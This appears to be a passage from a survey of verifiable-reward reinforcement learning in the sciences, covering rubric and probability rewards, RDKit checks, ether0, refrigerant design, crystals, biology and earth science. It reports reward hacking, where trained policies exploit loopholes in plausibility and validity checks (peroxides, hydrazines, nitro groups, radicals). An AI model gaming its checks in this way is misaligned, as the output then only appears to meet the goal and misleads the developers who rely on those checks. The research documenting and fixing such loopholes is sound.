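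A strong judge showed no such trend, but it couldn't make up for the rubric's flaws. Judges who compared whole responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. Criteria also need to be based partly on known answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a policy trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, while one trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0. Incomplete rubrics do limited harm, but reversed criteria do far more, cutting the score from 23.4 to 2.9 in one test.

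A rubric can transfer its author's knowledge of what makes a good answer, but it is less useful for judging a hypothesis the author didn't think of.

### The policy's own probabilities

Other methods do without a judge. They take the reference answer and ask how probable the policy considers it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026), the policy writes several solutions s₁, …, s_M to a question, and the reward for an answer a with reference a* is

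R = Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ) P(a* | sⱼ) / Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ)

where P(a | sⱼ) is the probability that the policy gives answer a after solution sⱼ. The formula averages the probability of the reference, giving most weight to the solutions that make a likely. One question asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference is "No". A response that ends "Quantum physics is not deterministic" earns a reward because the solutions that lead to this sentence also make "No" likely. A string match would reject it.

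The reward measures how strongly the policy associates a response with the answer, which doesn't always match correctness. On a counting question whose answer is 14, the response 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing, even though 13 is as wrong a count as 94. If every solution leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, both answers earn 0.5 and the policy learns nothing.

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and two general ones:

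| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| VeriFree, an earlier probability reward | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| Rules | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| general-verifier, a model judge | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| The new reward | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| The new reward averaged with rules | 49.0% | 52.5% |

Models trained with the new reward score about one point or less above those trained with rules, and training the smaller model took 67 hours instead of 55. When the training questions were mathematical, the rules worked marginally better. The new reward helps when a known answer can take many forms, but not when a question has no known answer. Every benchmark has answers that a program can check, so the results don't show whether the models got better at open-ended work.

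### Predictions that come true later

A hypothesis with no reference answer may still imply a measurable result. The policy can state a probability p that the result will occur, and the verifier can compute the reward once the measurement is made. The reward can be 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 70% scores 0.91 if the result occurs and 0.51 if it doesn't. If such results occur 70% of the time, that prediction averages 0.79, while a prediction of 100% averages 0.70, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual probability estimate.

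A reward based on the outcome of a prediction needs no judge or rubric, and the policy can't easily game it as long as someone else chooses what to predict. If the policy chose, it could get the most reward by predicting the obvious. A larger problem is that one outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He later attributed a similar anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, but that planet doesn't exist, and the anomaly was eventually explained by general relativity. An outcome-based reward would have strongly reinforced his method the first time and penalised it the second.

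Training also requires thousands of verdicts, and many experiments take months. Developers can shorten the wait by using results published after the model's training cutoff, as long as the model can't look them up.

### How much this matters

Mathematics provides the best argument that it matters little whether the search itself is checked. When OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, nobody had to grade the failed attempts because Lean could check the final proof. A search can be messy if its result can be checked. This also applies to some scientific problems, such as finding a formula that fits new data or a circuit that meets a specification.

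Others see checkable tasks as the exception. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. RLVR would tend to widen that gap because it improves models fastest where answers are easy to check. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to open-ended ones, but measuring this requires judgments that are hard to automate.

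GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval fits both views. The calculations were research-level physics, and physicists had already decided what was worth calculating.

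## Chemistry, materials science, biology and the earth sciences

The value of a rule-based verifier in a given science depends on how many useful questions a program can answer from the response alone, without a new measurement. In physics, a calculation can settle many questions. In chemistry, a program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule exactly, but measuring how well the molecule dissolves usually requires making it. Biologists depend on experiments even more.

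### How a program reads a molecule

SMILES, the usual text notation for molecules, lists the atoms in order. Atoms written next to each other share a bond, an equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Writers normally leave out hydrogen atoms, so ethanol is `CCO`.

RDKit, a free chemistry library, converts such a string into a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. It then checks each atom's valence, the number of bonds it forms. An uncharged carbon atom normally forms four, an oxygen atom two and a hydrogen atom one. If the string gives an atom fewer bonds than that, RDKit adds hydrogens to make up the difference. In `CCO`, the first carbon has one written bond, the second has two and the oxygen has one, so RDKit adds three hydrogens to the first carbon, two to the second and one to the oxygen, giving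 the formula C₂H₆O.

An atom with too many bonds makes a SMILES string invalid. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`. Adding an equals sign gives `CC(=O)=O`, in which the second carbon has one single bond and two double bonds. Each double bond counts as two, so the total is five, which exceeds carbon's limit of four, and RDKit reports an error.

Suppose a problem asks for a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O and an alcohol group, which is an oxygen atom bonded to a carbon and a hydrogen. The checks give:

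| Response | Molecule | Valid? | Formula | Alcohol group? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CCO` | Ethanol | Yes | C₂H₆O | Yes | Accept |
| `COC` | Dimethyl ether | Yes | C₂H₆O | No | Reject |
| `CC=O` | Acetaldehyde | Yes | C₂H₄O | No | Reject |
| `CC(=O)=O` | None | No | None | None | Reject |

The program finds the alcohol group by searching the graph for a pattern of atoms and bonds. The search is exact, but a person has to define the pattern. The simple definition above would also match acetic acid, which chemists don't call an alcohol.

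If only one molecule is correct, the program has to decide whether the response's string and the reference string describe the same graph. RDKit numbers the atoms independently of their order in the input, then writes a standard string from that numbering. `CCO` and `OCC` give the same standard string, so the program only has to compare standard strings. This method can also distinguish mirror-image molecules if the SMILES strings mark the difference. It can still reject an acceptable answer when one substance has two structures. For example, 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone constantly convert into each other by moving one hydrogen atom, but they have different standard strings.

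Similarity checks compare fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms that occur in each molecule. If one molecule has a such fragments, the other has b, and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

T = c / (a + b − c)

If two molecules have 40 fragments each and share 33, their similarity is 33/47, or 0.70, because they have 47 distinct fragments between them. The calculation is exact, but the developer chooses the threshold for counting molecules as similar enough.

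### Valid molecules and right ones

A valid string is weak evidence of a correct answer, as matching units are in physics. In *Logos*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to generate molecules from written descriptions. The GRPO reward combined validity with similarity to the reference molecule. On ChEBI-20, a benchmark of biochemical descriptions, 99.96% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were valid, but only 34.1% were the right molecule. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers were also almost always valid, and 55.9% were right. For OpenAI's GPT-5, 78.1% of answers were valid and 24.7% were right.

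Some notations make invalid answers impossible. In SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES, every string decodes to a valid molecule. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (Ouyang, Lan and Lin, 2026) uses a simplified form of it. Strings in this notation are longer, averaging 62 tokens for molecules from a standard collection, compared with 30 in SMILES.

Ouyang and colleagues reward a language model for properties that RDKit computes. These include logP, which measures how a substance divides between an oily solvent and water, and QED, which scores how much a molecule resembles known drugs. Some tasks also require a minimum similarity to a starting molecule. They report higher success rates than earlier methods and present these rewards as objective because they don't come from a learned reward model.

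The rewards are repeatable, so they meet the definition of a rule-based verifier. But RDKit calculates logP by adding up contributions for each type of atom. Chemists fitted these contributions to measurements rather than deriving them from the laws of physics, and the total can be wrong for a particular molecule.

Maximising such a score can also produce useless molecules. One task is to maximise "penalized logP", which is logP minus penalties for large rings and for molecules that look hard to make. In RDKit's formula, each extra CH₂ unit in a carbon chain adds about 0.39 to logP, and neither penalty does much to stop a plain chain from growing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising these scores in isolation may be of limited use.

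### ether0: rewards for 18 chemistry tasks

FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, combined exact checks, learned predictors and stored measurements to train ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters. It reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or a reaction. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe 640,730 training problems in 18 tasks. (The conference version, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, puts the number at 577,790.) The verdicts come from different places:

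| Task | Problems | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a systematic name into a structure | 74,994 | Match with the reference |
| Turn a description into a structure | 54,148 | Match with the reference |
| Predict the main product of a reaction | 61,205 | Match with the recorded product |
| Identify a natural substance from its formula and source | 74,164 | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference |
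| Complete a broken SMILES string | 74,990 | Validity and plausibility |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | 18,738 | Atom count and plausibility |
| Propose one with a given formula and groups | 74,562 | Atom count, groups and plausibility |
| Change a molecule's solubility | 115,977 | A learned predictor, structural checks and plausibility |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | 67,252 | A catalogue and a learned predictor |
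| Nine kinds of multiple-choice question | 15,849 | Match with the option that experiments support |

Learned predictors help grade answers to about 29% of the problems. These soft verifiers provide approximate checks for questions that no exact rule can answer. In the solubility task, a neural network called KDESol estimates how well the new molecule dissolves, while RDKit and a second program check the other conditions, such as keeping the molecule's core unchanged.

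A proposed synthesis must use starting materials from a catalogue of chemicals for sale, and the Molecular Transformer, a neural network that predicts reaction products, must predict that it yields the target molecule. This soft verifier found the right product only 64.1% of the time on ether0's test of reaction prediction. The synthesis problems may be easier for it, because FutureHouse built their targets from a list of standard reactions. Even so, training can reward a synthesis that would fail in the laboratory and penalise one that would work.

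The multiple-choice questions cover properties for which no accurate predictor exists, including smell, toxicity and whether a substance gets from the blood into the brain. The options are molecules, and earlier experiments determine the correct one. Answers can therefore be checked reliably without a new experiment, but few measurements exist. These questions make up only about 2.5% of the training set, and the category on light-sensitive molecules has 23 examples.

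### Training and results

ether0 began as Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model. It first imitated 14,021 shortened reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. FutureHouse didn't discard the texts with wrong answers, because R1 solved less than 1% of the problems in many tasks and the aim was only to teach the style. GRPO then trained separate specialist models for single tasks or groups of related ones. A new general model learned from 186,010 of the specialists' responses and went through GRPO on all the tasks together.

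In most of this training, a response earned 1 if it had the right format and met every condition, and 0 otherwise. The specialist for formulas and groups could also earn 0.5 for getting the formula right but missing another condition. An answer of dimethyl ether would earn 0.5 in the C₂H₆O example.

In up to 90% of the groups in a batch, every answer received the same reward, so the group gave no training signal. Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it. For reaction prediction, the share of useful groups stayed above 40% with the list but fell to nearly 20% in a run without it.

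An early experiment on synthesis planning skipped the imitation stage. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) report in *ether0*, a post on FutureHouse's website, that accuracy on one task with no worked examples stayed at 0% for about 100 steps, until the model happened to get a few answers right and began to improve. This fits the view that RLVR needs an occasional success to build on, and shows that the first can take a long time.

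The finished model, ether0, had the highest accuracy on every task that required it to write its own answer. The comparison included general models such as OpenAI's o1, two chemistry models, and four chemists who could use a drawing program but no databases. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%.

In reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, the soft verifier that graded ether0's syntheses, reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions from a different collection, and a version retrained on ether0's data stayed below 30%. Training therefore made ether0 better than its verifier at predicting reactions, at least on problems like those in its training set.

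Some of ether0's lead over general models may come from familiarity with the verifier. The tests apply the same plausibility check as the training, and Narayanan and colleagues say it rejects many answers in the string-completion and formula-matching tasks. Only ether0 had practised against this check. The systems in the comparison also date from 2025 or earlier.

The model's written reasoning got stranger as training went on. It invented words such as "reductamol" and mixed in other languages. After FutureHouse filtered out reasoning that contained Arabic letters, Cyrillic letters appeared in the next round of training. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage this.

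A verifier is particularly useful for tasks with many right answers. If the task is to add a hydroxyl group to a molecule with several free positions, a dataset of worked answers typically stores one result, but a verifier that searches the molecular graph can accept every correct one. Training on worked answers takes less compute, however. *BioMedGPT-Mol* (Zuo, Fan and Nie, 2025) trained a chemistry model mainly on 5.8 million worked examples and used reinforcement learning only for planning multi-step syntheses.

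### The loopholes in ether0's rewards

One question in FutureHouse's post asks for any molecule with the formula C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄. The formula belongs to a real substance, but the reward depends only on the atom count and on whether the molecule is plausible. If a draft molecule has one oxygen too few, the policy can insert one next to an existing oxygen. Doing this to ethanol gives `CCOO`, which has the formula C₂H₆O₂. This molecule is valid, but it is a peroxide, and peroxides are often unstable.

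The policy found this trick while FutureHouse was testing ways to judge plausibility, including hand-written rules, learned models and the QED score. The policy also added hydrazine groups (two nitrogen atoms bonded together) to make molecules more soluble. KDESol's solubility predictions may have been accurate, but hydrazines are often toxic and reactive, and the reward didn't penalize either property.

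The check that FutureHouse adopted compares each proposal with molecules that chemists have really made:

1. A program collects every ring from the known molecules, along with the surroundings of every atom up to two bonds away.
2. It stores them in Bloom filters, compact tables that quickly show whether an item is in a collection. They occasionally report an item that isn't there but never miss one that is.
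3. It cuts the proposed molecule into rings and fragments in the same way.
4. It rejects the molecule if any piece is missing from the tables.

The check will produce some false negatives, because it rejects any molecule with a new ring, even one a chemist could make. It can also accept a molecule whose pieces are all familiar but don't work together. Narayanan and colleagues still found the check essential.

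The policy still used far too many nitro groups (a nitrogen with two oxygens), which drug designers try to avoid. Nitro groups pass the plausibility check because they are common in real molecules. FutureHouse removed answers with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and a few other features from much of the data for the general model. In the last 50 steps of training, a correct answer without these features received a bonus of 1 on tasks with a plausibility check.

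The other responses determine how well the bonus discourages nitro groups. If a group of four has one clean correct answer, one correct answer with a nitro group and two wrong ones, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The answer with the nitro group therefore still becomes more probable. If all four are correct and two have nitro groups, those two each get an advantage of −1. The bonus therefore works best on problems that the policy can already solve.

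FutureHouse also trained ether0 to refuse requests for dangerous substances. The developers added a prepared refusal, with a reward of 1, to each group of responses to an unsafe question, so the group provided a training signal even if the model had not refused. In tests, the model refused 80% of unsafe questions.

### Refrigerants and the missing bond

A reward can include correct physics and still depend on learned predictions. In *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to propose fluids for air conditioners. Only about 300 refrigerants are known, and many are strong greenhouse gases.

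Learned models first predict basic properties from the SMILES string, such as the critical temperature, above which a gas can't become a liquid. A program then puts these values into an equation of state, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, and simulates a cooling cycle. One result is the coefficient of performance, the heat removed per unit of work:

COP = (h₁ − h₄)/(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the fluid's enthalpy (its heat content per kilogram) before and after the compressor, and h₄ is its enthalpy as it enters the part that absorbs heat. The formula is exact, but an error in the predicted critical temperature makes the result wrong.

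The reward weights performance in the cycle at 0.4, critical temperature at 0.4, molecular size at 0.1, and flammability and global warming potential at 0.05 each. A multiplier lowers the reward for molecules similar to those the policy has recently produced.

As training moved Goldszal and colleagues' policy away from the molecules it had learned from, it began to generate radicals, molecules with an unpaired electron. These had good predicted properties but are very unstable. RDKit's ordinary validity check accepts them because, when a SMILES string puts an atom in square brackets and states its hydrogens explicitly, RDKit adds no more. In `C[CH2]`, the second carbon has one bond to carbon and two to hydrogen, one short of the usual four, and RDKit accepts the string as a radical. The team added a check that every atom has its full valence, and treated radicals as invalid.

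The new rule fixed a fault that the researchers had noticed, but it doesn't test stability in general. In one of the paper's example candidates, `C(F)N(F)N(F)F`, every atom has its full number of bonds, but the molecule also has a nitrogen-nitrogen bond, which ether0's developers tried to discourage, and three nitrogen-fluorine bonds, which tend to make a compound reactive. Goldszal and colleagues say that some other candidates contain strained three-atom rings, which are known to be unstable.

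Training moved the molecules towards the target. The median critical temperature fell from 841 K to 403 K, inside the ideal range of 320 to 420 K, and the median size fell from 22 atoms to 9. But generating more molecules soon yielded few new candidates. Among 65,536 generated molecules, 786 distinct ones met the researchers' final conditions, and among about a million, only 894 did. Nobody had tested any of them in a laboratory when the paper came out.

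### Crystals

For a crystal, the response has to describe the repeating unit by giving its dimensions, the atoms in it and their positions. A program can then check the composition by counting atoms and reject a structure in which two atoms almost overlap.

Charge balance is another quick check. In table salt, NaCl, sodium has a charge of +1 and chlorine −1, so the total is zero. NaCl₂ would have a total of −1, so it fails. Choosing the charges is the hard part, since many elements have several possible ones. In magnetite, Fe₃O₄, the four oxygens contribute −8. If every iron atom has a charge of +2, the total is −2, and if every one has +3, the total is +1. Magnetite actually has one iron with +2 and two with +3, which balances. A checker that assigns one charge to each element would reject it. The rule also doesn't apply to alloys, whose atoms share their electrons.

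To check symmetry, a program looks for rotations, reflections and shifts that leave the crystal unchanged, and uses them to identify which of the 230 space groups it belongs to. The program needs a tolerance because the atomic positions in the input are rounded. If the tolerance is too small, it misses a real symmetry, and if it is too large, it finds one that doesn't exist. A crystal that passes all these checks can still be unstable.

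A compound's stability depends on its energy. Suppose elements A and B could form AB, but they also form A₃B and AB₃. A mixture of A₃B and AB₃ in equal amounts has the same composition as AB. If the mixture has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts per atom and AB has −0.45, AB can release energy by turning into the mixture. AB then lies 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the convex hull, the lowest energy that any combination of known compounds reaches at that composition.

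They usually compute these energies with density functional theory, an approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics. This method is too slow for millions of verdicts, so developers often use a learned potential, a neural network trained to reproduce its results. In the example, an error of just over 0.05 in either energy could reverse the verdict. A learned potential is also a soft verifier, and a policy may find crystals whose energy the potential underestimates.

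Developers already use such rewards to train crystal generators. Chemeleon2 uses GRPO to train a diffusion model instead of a language model. The diffusion model turns random noise into a crystal structure. According to Chemeleon2's guide, ordinary generators favour familiar compounds, while discovery requires searching beyond them. Chemeleon2 therefore also rewards compositions that differ from common ones. This reward encourages variety but does not test whether the crystals can exist.

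Language models can also generate crystal structures as text. PLaID++, a 2025 model based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned from its own samples after a program had sorted them by predicted stability, novelty and symmetry. Its training used a method that learns from pairs of better and worse samples, rather than GRPO.

### Sequences and cells

The exact rules of biology mostly concern sequences. DNA is written in four letters, and a cell reads a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or a stop signal, so a program can translate a gene into a protein with a 64-entry table. It can also find the complementary strand or search for a pattern.

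Suppose the task is to remove the pattern GAATTC, where a common laboratory enzyme cuts DNA, from a gene without changing the protein it encodes. The codons GAA and TTC stand for glutamic acid and phenylalanine. A response that changes GAA to GAG passes because both codons stand for glutamic acid, but one that changes GAA to GAC fails because GAC stands for aspartic acid. The check has a few complications, such as the slightly different genetic code in human mitochondria, but they are easy to state in the question.

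A program can't calculate from a gene's sequence alone how much of its protein a cell will make, because that also depends on the type of cell, the other active genes and the conditions. No formula predicts the effects of switching off a gene, and even repeats of the same experiment can give different results.

Researchers at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative used soft verifiers to train rbio1 (2025), a language model that reasons about biology. Typical questions ask whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. In one version, a model of cells trained on earlier experiments scored the answers, so training needed no new measurements. Other versions used stored knowledge about genes, and some combined several sources. rbio1 did well on PerturbQA, a benchmark of such questions with measured answers, so it evidently learned some real biology from the soft verifiers.

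The main risk is that the policy also learns the predictor's mistakes. In a simple version of such a reward, the predictor gives a probability q that the second gene changes, and the reward is q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no". If q is 0.6, the policy gets a higher reward for answering "yes", even if experiments show no change. Perfect training would make the policy match the predictor on every question.

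If the predictor's mistakes are random, the policy may still become more accurate than the predictor. But if the predictor always overestimates the effect of a certain family of genes, the policy will learn to do the same. Combining predictors helps if they make different mistakes, but many are trained on the same few large experiments. Developers can detect a shared error only by comparing the policy's answers with measurements that none of the predictors has used.

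### The atmosphere and the oceans

Earth science has exact conservation rules. In a river basin, rainfall must equal evaporation plus runoff plus the change in stored water. If a response states 900 mm of rain, 500 mm of evaporation and 350 mm of runoff, stored water must rise by 50 mm. A program can check the sum, but the evaporation figure may be wrong even when the sum is correct.

For more detailed questions, scientists solve flow equations on a grid. The models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* learned to write solvers for two kinds of flow, shallow-water waves and water moving through porous rock, but they did not learn to explain floods or droughts.

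The refrigerant study comes closest to climate science because it computes global warming potential, the warming that a kilogram of gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The warming from the gas is

RE × τ × (1 − e^(−100/τ))

where RE is the heat that a kilogram traps at any moment and τ is the gas's average lifetime in years. For a gas that lasts one or two years, the last factor is practically 1, so the result is proportional to the lifetime. If a predictor gives one year and the truth is two, the computed warming is half what it should be. The lifetime depends on how fast the gas reacts with a molecule called OH, and the training set for that reaction had only 937 substances.

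The reward for warming potential had little influence. The trained model's molecules had a median warming potential of 13, which gives a reward of about 0.15. Because this reward has a weight of 0.05, the low score lowers the total reward by only 0.04 points out of a possible 1.

Weather forecasts are better suited to RLVR than climate projections, because a program could score a policy's stated probabilities of rain against measurements within days. Climate projections take decades to test, so a verifier would have to rely on a climate model and would pass on that model's errors.

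### Does a new science only need new checkers?

Qu and colleagues suggest that extending QuantumQA's framework to another science only requires new checkers. How much those checkers could test varies a lot:

| Science | Checked exactly | Approximated by a program | Needs an experiment or observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Algebra, units, conservation of stated quantities | Numerical solutions | Whether the equations describe the system |
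| Chemistry | Valence, formula, required groups | Solubility, logP, reaction products | Yield, toxicity, long-term stability |
| Materials science | Composition, balance of stated charges, symmetry within a tolerance | Energy and stability | Whether anyone can make the material |
| Biology | Translation of genes, patterns in sequences | Effects of switching off a gene | What happens in a living cell |
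| Earth sciences | Sums of water, mass and energy | Flow, weather and climate | What actually happened, and where |

The claim holds for the software. RDKit could replace the scripts for quantum states, and the framework's separate verdict for a check that can't run would be useful in every field. But extending the framework to another science also requires rules for deciding when two answers are equivalent, as well as that science's laws, because the same answer can take different forms in each subject. SCI-VerifyBench, a September 2025 benchmark for verifiers in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, therefore includes answers rewritten according to each subject's conventions.

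ether0 suggests that the claim underestimates the work. Besides RDKit, FutureHouse needed two learned predictors, a catalogue of chemicals, tables of known fragments and thousands of measurements. It also had to replace its plausibility check after training exposed the loopholes, which a developer who wrote the checkers in advance could easily have missed.

In biology, most of the interesting checks would return "could not run". QuantumQA's reward then relies on the semantic score, which a language model assigns. Even if a developer wrote checkers for every exact rule in the table, the reward could still come mostly from that score.
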